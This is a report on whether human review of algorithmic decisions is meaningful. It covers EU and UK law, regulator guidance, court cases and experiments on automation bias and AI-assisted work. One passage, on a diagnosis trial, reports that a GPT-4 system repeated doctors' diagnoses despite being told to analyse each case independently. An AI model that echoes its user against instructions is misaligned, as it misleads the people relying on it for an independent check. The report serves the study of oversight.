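The CJEU's judgment was about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman identified only as OQ failed to get a loan after SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held and wanted some of it erased. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

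The German court handling her case had found that the bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU held that a score with that much influence is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, nobody would have to explain the score to the applicant, because SCHUFA would not count as the decision-maker and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The judges did not need to examine what any bank employee had done after seeing a score. The ruling stops a company that produces automated judgments from avoiding responsibility by pointing to its clients' staff, but it gives little guidance on how to recognise a good reviewer. It also sets no threshold for how heavily a bank must rely on a score. A bank could follow a score nearly every time because its staff have stopped thinking, or because they have checked the score and found it accurate.

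In an April 2023 ruling, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the qualifications and actions of human reviewers. Drivers had brought a claim against Uber, which had deactivated their accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber said that members of a risk team in Kraków had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court held that Uber had failed to show that the team's part was much more than purely symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications the reviewers had or shown that anyone had spoken to the drivers. The company said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised what it described as its meaningful human review process.

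The Uber ruling is more useful for judging individual reviewers because the court considered what they knew and did. The ruling also leaves the company to prove that the review was real. Even a government can have trouble proving this. In August 2025, the Dutch data-protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025), told the country's tax authority, the Belastingdienst, that selecting people as a risk must not have significant consequences for them until a human has meaningfully intervened. According to the Belastingdienst, the regulator was concerned that human intervention after a selection was not always meaningful, or that the tax authority had not yet been able to show that it was.

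### What a reviewer needs

The Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, turned the EU criteria into practical questions for organisations in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft it issued for consultation in March. The final guidance followed in July and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, still requires reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs.

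That requirement matters because the software may have missed something. An algorithm might treat an unusually large sum as a sign of fraud when somebody has only misplaced a comma. It might flag an employee for clocking in late when they had been at the dentist. A reviewer can catch these mistakes only if they can see the relevant information and add to it or correct it. A reviewer who sees only a risk score of 0.5 and two buttons has little information to review.

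To assess competence, the regulator suggests asking whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm, and whether they know how it reaches its results and how often it is wrong. The draft recommends a team when one person may not have all the knowledge needed, such as a doctor who knows the medicine but not the statistics. It also cites an Austrian ruling that organisations must train and instruct reviewers not to adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

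Formal authority to override an algorithm may mean little in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but their handbook said that the system recorded every change. One adviser recalled a trainer warning them not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Advisers rarely overrode the algorithm. EDPS, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

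The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also warns that people struggle to defend their own judgment against a number. In one of its examples, a recruiter interviews a candidate and concludes that the candidate lacks leadership. The recruiter then sees that an algorithm has scored the candidate's leadership at 9, based on a cover letter. The recruiter has only an impression to counter the score, although the interview was probably better evidence than the letter. One remedy is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the algorithm's.

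The United Kingdom's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as fully automated when there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can also make regulations that say which kinds of involvement count. Such regulations could make the test clearer, but they could also let a government count weak review as meaningful.

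The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* also relaxed the ban on automated decisions, and most of its main data-protection provisions were in force by February 2026. British organisations can now generally automate decisions that don't use sensitive data, such as health records, if they inform the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. British companies therefore have less reason than EU companies to fake human involvement, because they can usually admit that a decision is automated and keep the process by providing these safeguards.

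### Doctors who took 1.2 seconds

The Dutch regulator says that the right amount of review time depends on the context. Some reviews are clearly too short, however. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the American health insurer Cigna. PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna would pay for with that diagnosis. If they did not match, a company doctor signed off on the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors used this method to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took about 10 seconds to submit a batch of 50.

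Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI and helped the company pay for routine procedures faster. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anybody care.

The reply makes the consequences sound less severe, but a patient whose claim is denied may still have to pay the bill. It also does not explain what the doctors contributed. If comparing two codes is enough to decide whether Cigna should pay, the company could let the software do it and call the denial automated. If the decision can depend on the patient's history, the doctors needed to consider that history, and nobody could have done so in 1.2 seconds. European law did not apply to these claims, but it is hard to see how the doctors could have met its requirement to consider all the relevant data.

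A doctor can approve the output of a simple matching rule like PxDx's as thoughtlessly as that of a neural network.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, treats oversight partly as a matter of product design. Under Article 14, providers, the Act's term for companies that develop AI systems, must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, education and credit scoring. The European Commission has estimated that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

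DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) summarises what the design must enable an overseer to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do;
- monitor it and detect anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output, and disregard or override it;
- interrupt the system if necessary.

Article 26 requires the organisations that use the systems, called deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

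Under the original Act, these duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. On that timetable, Article 14 did not yet bind companies in December 2026. Some of the other changes under discussion could also have affected the quality of oversight. According to the National Law Review's *EDPB-EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation* (2026), the EU's data-protection bodies wanted companies to keep their duty to ensure that staff know enough about AI.

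In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto argue that Article 14 presumes overseers have almost superhuman capacities. An employee who could do everything the article lists for a complex system might be better qualified than some of its developers. But the Act requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks and autonomy, and does not require every overseer to be an engineer.

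### Who is responsible for automation bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It makes the provider responsible for enabling overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the deployer should have this duty instead, or at least share it, because the bias occurs among people working for the deployer.

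Psychologists have linked automation bias to tiredness, workload, training, task complexity, accountability for results and the design of the screen. A provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer decides whether a reviewer gets 20 files a day or 200. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat their duty as a mere requirement to notify. An insurer could then show its doctors a warning about automation bias and still expect them to deny a claim every 1.2 seconds.

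In the Act's defence, Article 26 already requires deployers to supply training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier use the same article to argue that deployers should share the duty to make overseers aware of the bias, which is a plausible interpretation. But Article 26 does not mention time. "Support" could include enough time to read the file, but the drafters could easily have made that explicit.

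Awareness may also be the wrong goal. Knowing about automation bias doesn't make a reviewer less tired, and a lighter workload can reduce the bias without making the reviewer more aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want oversight to be effective in practice. They recommend that the technical standards being written for the Act refer to the latest research on how people work with AI, including research on the opposite error of trusting an algorithm too little.

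Enforcement would be difficult under either approach, because one bad decision seldom proves that a reviewer was biased. The reviewer may have considered the case carefully and made an ordinary mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine records such as the time stamps on decisions.

Sometimes a decision has no agreed right answer. Suppose ten men and ten women apply for a job, and the software selects four of the men and three of the women for interview. The women's selection rate is 75 percent of the men's. If the provider has set 80 percent as the minimum fair ratio, the result fails, but the difference is one person, and the overseer may reasonably consider the process fair. An outsider could not easily tell whether the overseer had exercised judgment or had just accepted the software's selection.

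Meeting the AI Act's requirements would not necessarily satisfy the GDPR's Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier infer this from the SCHUFA ruling, in which the credit score's influence on the whole process mattered more than the formal powers of whoever made the last decision. A bank could buy a well-designed system, train its staff, and warn them about automation bias, but still be making automated decisions if the staff almost always follow the system.

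### What counts as evidence of oversight?

The EDPS's 2025 paper on human oversight recommends that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the decisions are automated and add effective oversight. The paper adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Operators need a way to intervene, access to the information needed to evaluate a decision, the freedom to override it, and "fitting intentions", meaning they want to prevent harm.

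Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why the last condition matters. From 2016 to 2019, the government compared tax records with the incomes welfare recipients had reported, and sent debt notices when the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices. EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review, under internal targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. In theory, these employees had the power and understanding to stop a wrong notice, but the targets discouraged them from doing so.

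In May 2026, the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* turned the paper into a self-assessment for EU institutions. It includes many of the records that Uber and the Dutch tax authority lacked and that might have helped them. The table below lists some of the main evidence and how each kind could mislead.

| What the organisation wants to show | Evidence on the checklist | How it could mislead |
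|---|---|---|
| Reviewers disagree with the system when they should | A record and analysis of every override | Few overrides may mean a good system or passive staff |
| They have enough time | A maximum workload per shift and average reaction times | A slow click is not always a careful one |
| They notice mistakes | Error-detection rates, including for planted anomalies | Staff may be more alert if they expect a test |
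| They can still decide for themselves | Periodic decisions without the system's help | They may defer again when the system returns |
| They can halt the system | A formal power to stop it without reprisals | Staff may not trust the promise |
| Somebody checks their work | Audits of a sample of decisions, for example 10 percent | The harm may already have happened |

An override rate alone can't show whether human oversight is real or a rubber stamp. According to EDPS, an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. The officers did an excellent job if the system was right in 95 percent of cases and they caught all its mistakes, but they let many mistakes through if it was right in only 80 percent. DLA Piper makes the same point about companies with almost no overrides.

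Collecting the evidence can also change how people behave. The Polish advisers knew that the system recorded their changes, which was one reason they made so few. If managers set a target for overrides instead, reviewers might reject good recommendations to meet it. The Dutch regulator recognises that monitoring can discourage reviewers from challenging an algorithm, and suggests that organisations carry it out and explain it carefully. Appeals and complaints are useful additional evidence because they come from outside the organisation, although many people never appeal.

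The EDPS says that the checklist is not a formal compliance test. An organisation could tick most of the boxes while its reviewers learned very little about each case. Still, a completed checklist is much better evidence of real oversight than a signature. If an auditor knew how long reviewers took, how often they disagreed with the system and what happened when it was wrong, they could rule out the worst cases of rubber-stamping with some confidence.

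### Does requiring a human make things worse?

Some researchers think oversight rules can do harm even when lawmakers mean well. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies from around the world. He found that the policies assumed people could do things that the evidence suggested they could not, such as reliably recognising when an algorithm's advice was wrong. Human oversight could then legitimise a flawed or controversial algorithm without making it much safer, because a government could defend the algorithm by saying that a human always made the final decision.

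Green proposes moving the main check from the individual to the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and give evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to review the justification and approve or reject it.

His argument is strongest against rules that treat the mere presence of a human as a safeguard. The AI Act has something close to such a rule. It lets a provider decide that a system in a sensitive area is not high-risk if, for instance, the system only checks an assessment that a human has already completed and is not meant to replace or influence it without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on the system anyway, and that no authority checks the provider's judgment beforehand. A human who may add nothing can therefore help a system avoid the rules on oversight.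 The exception does not cover systems that profile people, which the Act always treats as high-risk in these areas.

The argument has less force against Article 22, because a useless reviewer does not legitimise a decision under that rule, and a company that relied on one may have broken the law. The EDPS also accepts much of Green's point. In its checklist, it says that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not go into use until its developers have dealt with the risks. But the checklist is only advice, and organisations under pressure to save money may ignore it.

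Institutional review can't fully replace individual reviewers. A public body might approve a fair and accurate benefits algorithm that still goes wrong for someone whose address field is blank because they have a protected address. That person needs an official who can review and correct the decision. EDPS describes a proposal by Johann Laux that combines the two approaches. Organisations would have to justify their systems and publish tests of how well oversight works. They would also rotate overseers and have several people decide together, and those affected could go to court. Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes be wrong or biased, which seems more realistic than expecting each of them to be vigilant.

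Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the blame for a failure often falls on someone who had little power to prevent it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its speed sensors iced up and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions, after years in which automation had done most of the flying. They made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that the system had put them in a position where people perform badly, and that blaming them protected the technology's reputation.

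An oversight rule can create the same kind of position in an office. When something goes wrong, the company can blame the named person who was supposed to catch the error.

The best reply is that the law does not have to place responsibility on the overseer. The GDPR imposes its duties on the organisation that controls the data processing, so Uber had to answer for the review in Kraków. The EDPS wants organisations to respond to failures by looking for underlying causes, such as a badly designed alert or an impossible workload. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says reviewers should be free to reject an algorithm's output without being punished for a mistake, but also that they may still face consequences for wrong decisions. It does not explain how to reconcile the two.

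A company can still discipline the clerk, and a prosecutor can still charge the driver, as happened after the Uber crash in Tempe. Blaming the overseer is reasonable if they had the time, information and authority to act and still didn't look, but not if they had only 1.2 seconds.

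## How often do people accept AI output that is wrong?

Oversight rules rely on reviewers noticing when software has made a mistake. Researchers can test this by giving people wrong advice and counting how often they end up with the wrong answer. In the experiments described here, the rate ranged from about one in eight to about four in five. In other experiments, people ignored advice that was better than their own judgment.

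### Pilots who shut down the wrong engine

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In 1992, Mosier and colleagues gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist that told them to shut down the engine that was not burning. Seventy-five percent followed the advice, although other cockpit instruments contradicted it. With a traditional checklist, 25 percent made the same mistake, so only the errors above that rate can be attributed to the automation.

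*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) uses the engine fire to illustrate an error of **commission**, in which someone follows a wrong instruction from the system. In an error of **omission**, someone fails to act because the system gave no warning. For example, a pilot on autopilot may fail to correct a drift from the planned altitude because no alarm has sounded, even though the altimeter shows the problem. Most of the recent experiments test errors of commission, which are easier to stage.

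Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx also distinguish between weak and strong automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the system without looking at readily available evidence that contradicts it, which resembles negligence. In the strong form, they know about the contrary evidence but follow the system anyway, deferring to it as a higher authority.

An engineer who never opens the stress calculation for an AI-designed bracket shows weak automation bias. One who opens it, sees that the steel is too thin and signs anyway because the software is usually right shows strong automation bias. More time or a clearer display might help the first engineer understand the work, but would probably do little for the second, who understood the problem and didn't act on it. Most experiments can't distinguish the two cases because researchers record people's answers and not what they noticed.

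Jovchevski and colleagues sensibly distinguish automation bias from errors that occur because an unreasonable workload prevents people from checking. They consider such errors a misuse of the system. On that view, the Cigna doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each claim may not have shown automation bias if the company's process gave them no real chance to check.

### Wrong advice for radiologists, doctors and teachers

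In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) on a standard scale. They thought they were seeing suggestions from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 81.3 to 24.8 percent. It fell less for very experienced radiologists, from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

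*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

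Doctors whose chatbot recommendations contained errors scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for doctors whose recommendations had no errors. They listed the right diagnosis first in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the other group. Using the chatbot was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of both groups used it.

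The drop was presumably larger on the three cases that contained errors, since the averages include three cases that didn't. But the trial had no group without AI, so the gap combines two effects. Bad advice may have led some doctors to a wrong diagnosis they would otherwise have avoided, and others may have missed a diagnosis that good advice would have given them. Another experiment suggests that the first effect is real. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice lowered accuracy well below the level people reached without it.

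*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether people defer more to a machine than to a colleague. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10, and a list of which of its five answers were correct. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an algorithm had.

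When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an algorithm ended up an average of 1.58 points from the fair mark, compared with 1.38 points for those who thought it came from a colleague. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the distance from the fair mark by 0.30 points, or 22 percent. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

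The 22 percent figure makes the effect sound bigger than it was, since 0.3 points is not much on a ten-point scale. The teachers' overall inaccuracy is more surprising. They only had to count the correct answers, yet they were well over a point away from the fair mark whoever had set the original mark, and 1.9 points away after a lenient mark from a colleague. Some teachers may have had their own views on how to mark the exercise, but much of what looks like deference to AI may be reluctance to overrule any existing mark.

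It is also unclear why harshness mattered. "When it's being strict, people read that as competence," Megalokonomou said in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*. The evidence for this is thin, because teachers answered questions about the grader's competence only after choosing a mark. They also rated the algorithm's ability lower than a colleague's in both versions.

### People can also trust AI too little

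*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised January 2026) reports an incentivised online experiment on fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements were true or false, often with the help of an AI system's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. The estimates were calibrated, so about 90 percent of statements rated 0.9 were true.

If the AI's estimate is *x*, a person who always sides with the AI will be right with probability max(*x*, 1 − *x*), so an estimate of 0.95 or 0.05 would give 95 percent accuracy. The researchers compared this with *V*(*x*), the probability that people classified a statement correctly after seeing that estimate. When the AI was confident, *V*(*x*) was significantly lower than max(*x*, 1 − *x*), so people would have done better by agreeing with it.

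Participants relied on the AI too little, mainly because they had too much faith in their own information. They gave the AI's estimates about the right weight. At least 7.7 percent of their wrong answers came from mistakes in combining the two. They also made less effort when the AI was confident, as critics of automation would expect, but this did little harm to the quality of their own judgments.

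Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that showing radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. If a radiologist and an AI system both react to the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had relied on separate information.

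Doctors may also gain little from a chatbot that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with a chatbot scored 76 percent and those without scored 74 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. The chatbot alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have ignored good advice, and others may not have known how to ask for it.

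When the AI is better than the person, human checking can make the results worse, as happened in research reported by Medical Economics. Suppose a bank's software decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 900 right. If a reviewer corrects half of the 100 mistakes but also overrules one in ten of the correct decisions, the bank gains 50 correct decisions and loses 90, which leaves it with 860.

Findings of over-reliance and under-reliance can both be correct. Someone who gave a good AI system exactly the right weight would still sometimes accept its mistakes. Experiments with planted errors measure how often people accept such mistakes, while experiments that average over every case also count the times people should have followed the AI and didn't. A radiologist can therefore trust AI too little overall and still do badly when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong answer is excusable when the evidence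 is ambiguous, but not for teachers who had the list of correct answers in front of them.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The largest study of AI assistance described here was a trial in routine breast-cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The software sent high-risk examinations to two radiologists and the rest to one (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). It also marked suspicious areas in the images, according to Lund University.

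Radiologists detected 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5 percent of the women who did not have cancer, so using AI did not lead to more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were slightly less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women instead of 1.76, but that difference could easily be due to chance. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* adds that AI reduced the amount of reading by 44.2 percent.

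This is strong evidence that people working with AI can do better than people alone. The radiologists were specialists, the patients were real and the software's mistakes occurred naturally. The result is even more impressive because one person, instead of two, read many of the examinations.

However, these figures measure how well the whole screening arrangement performed, not how independently the radiologists judged. Even with AI, screening missed about one cancer in five. In some of those cases, the software may have rated an examination as low-risk and the only radiologist may have read it less carefully as a result, which would be an error of omission. The overall detection rate can't show how often that happened. A screening programme might reasonably accept a few such errors if it finds more cancers in total, but it should not assume that its radiologists would notice if the software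 became less accurate.

### What separates the results?

**Expertise** helps in some studies and not in others. Experience gave the radiologists in the 2023 study some protection. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, also found that more training greatly reduced automation bias, though the sample was very small. But a later study by Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones. In a study covered by Digital Health Insights, doctors were no better than lay people at spotting an AI system's classification errors.

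Among the Greek teachers, the AI label had a clear effect on those who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but no clear effect on those who were older, had less education or felt less confident. Goulas and colleagues warn that some of these differences are uncertain. Still, skill at the task seems more likely to help people catch errors than general education or familiarity with technology. Experts can also wrongly reject correct AI output, and Medical Economics notes that distrust of algorithms is strongest among highly trained people.

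**Time pressure** probably makes people more likely to accept wrong output, but none of the recent experiments described here varied the time available, so they don't show how much it matters. They do show that having time is not enough to prevent this. The doctors in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, and the Greek teachers had only one exercise to mark. Automation bias also occurs when people have no other task to distract them.

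The error rate and the way people discover it differ greatly between experiments. In the 2023 mammography study, suggestions were wrong in 30 percent of the later cases, and in the Pakistani trial they were wrong in half of the cases for one group. Reviewers of a real system might see a mistake in one file out of 50, which gives them less reason to be suspicious and fewer chances to learn where the system fails. First impressions may also matter. In some studies, people who saw the AI fail early became less willing to follow it, though such people can also become too reluctant to use it.

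The form of the advice may explain some of the difference. The fact-checkers saw a calibrated probability, so they could tell when the AI was uncertain. The radiologists in the 2023 study and the Greek teachers saw only a definite answer. Earlier research has found that automation bias is stronger when a system recommends a specific action than when it only helps with the analysis.

**Incentives** could also matter, since people might check more carefully when they are paid for accuracy, but the evidence is indirect. The fact-checking experiment was incentivised, whereas the Greek teachers earned a €0.50 donation to charity for completing the survey. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so any difference in their results can't safely be attributed to incentives.

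The Dutch regulator has suggested that reviewers decide before they see the algorithm's answer. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the order of judgment with 70 American doctors, who diagnosed written cases using a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis first, while others gave their own answers first and then revised them.

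Doctors scored 85 percent when they saw the AI's analysis before doing their own and 82 percent when they saw it afterward, compared with 75 percent using only conventional resources. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. This counts slightly against the Dutch suggestion, but the researchers had not planted any errors and the AI alone scored 87 percent, so being influenced by it usually helped. An experiment with wrong advice would be a fairer test of whether deciding first protects people.

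The trial also found that the AI often repeated the doctor's diagnoses when it could see them, even though the researchers had told it to analyse each case independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the doctor had gone first, but only 3 percent when the AI had. Reviewers who want an independent check should therefore reach their own answer before seeing the AI's, and keep it hidden from the AI.

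In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish screening study, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. The AI could send an examination to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This method worked better than conventional reading and stopped the AI from influencing the radiologists' first judgments.

### Which remedies worked?

A warning is the easiest remedy to apply. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments with an invented disease. Participants classified pictures of tissue as positive or negative by whether dark or light cells were in the majority. An AI system suggested an answer for each of 60 pictures and was wrong about ten of them, all of which had the same narrow 60–40 split between dark and light cells. The table shows how often participants misclassified those ten pictures.

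| Experiment | What participants received | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1: 175 students | AI, with a note that 20% of its advice was wrong | 13% |
| | AI, with a note that 80% of its advice was correct | 20% |
| | AI, with no information about accuracy | 29% |
| 2: 198 people online | AI, with a general warning about errors and bias | About 17% |
| | AI, with no warning | About 30% |
| 3: 243 people online | AI, with the same general warning | 32% |
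| | AI, with no warning | 35% |
| | The warning, but no AI | 4% |

In the first two experiments, telling people how often the AI was wrong cut their errors by more than half, even though the two notes in Experiment 1 contained the same information. The third experiment repeated the second with a slightly larger sample, but the warning made almost no difference while people were using the AI. A hospital should not depend on a remedy with such inconsistent results.

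Participants without AI rarely misclassified these pictures, so the advice caused most of the errors. The advice did help on pictures with the opposite 60–40 split, where the AI was right. Across both kinds, participants in the third experiment misclassified about 3.8 of the 20 hardest pictures with AI and no warning, 3.7 with AI and a warning, and 1.7 without AI.

Participants followed many of the AI's errors even though they knew it made mistakes. In the third experiment, more than 80 percent of the participants with AI said they had noticed errors, and their average estimate of the error rate was about 20 percent, close to the true rate of 17 percent. Megalokonomou said, "It's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong." The finding casts doubt on the AI Act's emphasis on awareness.

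The AI also influenced participants after the researchers switched it off. Those who had used it without a warning misclassified 24 percent of the pictures of the kind it had got wrong, compared with 15 percent for those who had been warned and 6 percent for those who had never used it. Vicente and Matute see the warning as beneficial, but the difference between 24 and 15 percent was not statistically significant. Reviewers may likewise learn a system's mistakes, which complicates testing them by having them occasionally work without it.

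Warnings can also backfire. In an earlier study by Gaba and colleagues, people who read a warning about bias became less likely to trust a model that was fair. A warning that makes people distrust all of a system's output is useful only if the system is poor.

Explanations of the AI's reasoning sometimes reduce over-reliance, but can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. A 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. How hard an answer is to check probably matters more, because people are more likely to defer when checking is difficult. A bracket drawing that links each dimension to a calculation the engineer can rerun should therefore be safer than one with a confidently worded explanation, although this is an inference that these experiments did not test.

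It is hard to tell how much training helps. In the Pakistani trial, bad advice still influenced doctors after 20 hours of training, but all of them had been trained, so nobody knows whether they would have done worse without it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos are developing a programme to train teachers to oversee AI. Jovchevski and colleagues propose tools called "reflection machines" and "defeaters", which would add some friction to decisions so that people think before accepting a recommendation.

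The most carefully tested remedy is to divide the cases between the person and the AI. The fact-checking researchers measured how well people used the AI's estimates, predicted the accuracy of five arrangements, and then tested them in a second experiment. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The best arrangement let the AI decide alone when it was confident and gave people the uncertain cases, along with the AI's estimate. Leaving out the estimate made almost no difference.

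When people had to make every decision, showing them the AI's estimate was significantly better than giving them no help. A signal with three levels, such as "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", worked about as well as an exact probability.

Dividing the cases reserves human attention for the statements that need it most, but it depends on the AI being calibrated. If the AI were confident in its wrong answers, reviewers would not see its worst mistakes. Dividing the cases also improves accuracy by removing people from many of the decisions, which is often not what lawmakers want. A bank in the EU that divided its loan applications this way would need one of the GDPR's exceptions to automate decisions on the easy ones.

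### From the laboratory to routine work

These percentages are not good estimates of how often engineers or loan officers accept wrong answers in their everyday work. The researchers chose how often the AI was wrong, and sometimes made its mistakes easy to see to ensure that people had the evidence to correct them. Real errors are likely to be rarer and harder to recognise. If teachers don't fully correct a mark that conflicts with a list in front of them, they may correct subtler mistakes even less, but the experiment did not test that.

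Real work also puts people under different pressures from those in an experiment. Some Polish job-centre advisers had a backlog of files and a manager who disliked overrides, while a volunteer in a half-hour experiment has neither. But a doctor who knows the patient may look more carefully than a volunteer classifying imaginary tissue samples, whose mistakes harm nobody. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make people either rely more on AI or use their own judgment more.

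People who use the same system for months may learn where it is weak, which participants in a short experiment have little chance to do. They may also stop checking after hundreds of correct answers. The technology also changes. The Pakistani trial used GPT-4o, which was far behind the best models by December 2026. A better model gives fewer wrong answers, but the remaining ones may be more convincing. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but notes that the studies it reviewed had not tested this directly.

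An organisation that wants to know how often its own reviewers accept wrong output has to measure it. It could plant a few known mistakes in their normal work, as the EDPS checklist suggests, and count how many they catch. It would also have to count how often they reject correct output, because reviewers can catch every planted mistake by rejecting everything.

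## Do people understand the work they make with AI?

Someone can hand in correct work and still be unable to explain it, remember it or change it later. Experiments with planted mistakes rarely detect this, because they count wrong answers and don't measure what people know about the right ones. Other studies test people after they have finished a task, usually with the AI switched off. Many of these are about programming, where a researcher can check that the code runs and then ask its author how it works.

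### Learning a new tool with AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software developers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole answer. After at most 35 minutes, everyone took a quiz, without AI, on reading code, finding errors in it and the ideas behind Trio. The quiz did not include writing code, because AI can easily fix syntax errors.

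The developers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and those without it 67 percent, according to *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, and that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors. The developers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how.

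Scores within the AI group depended heavily on how people had used the assistant:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
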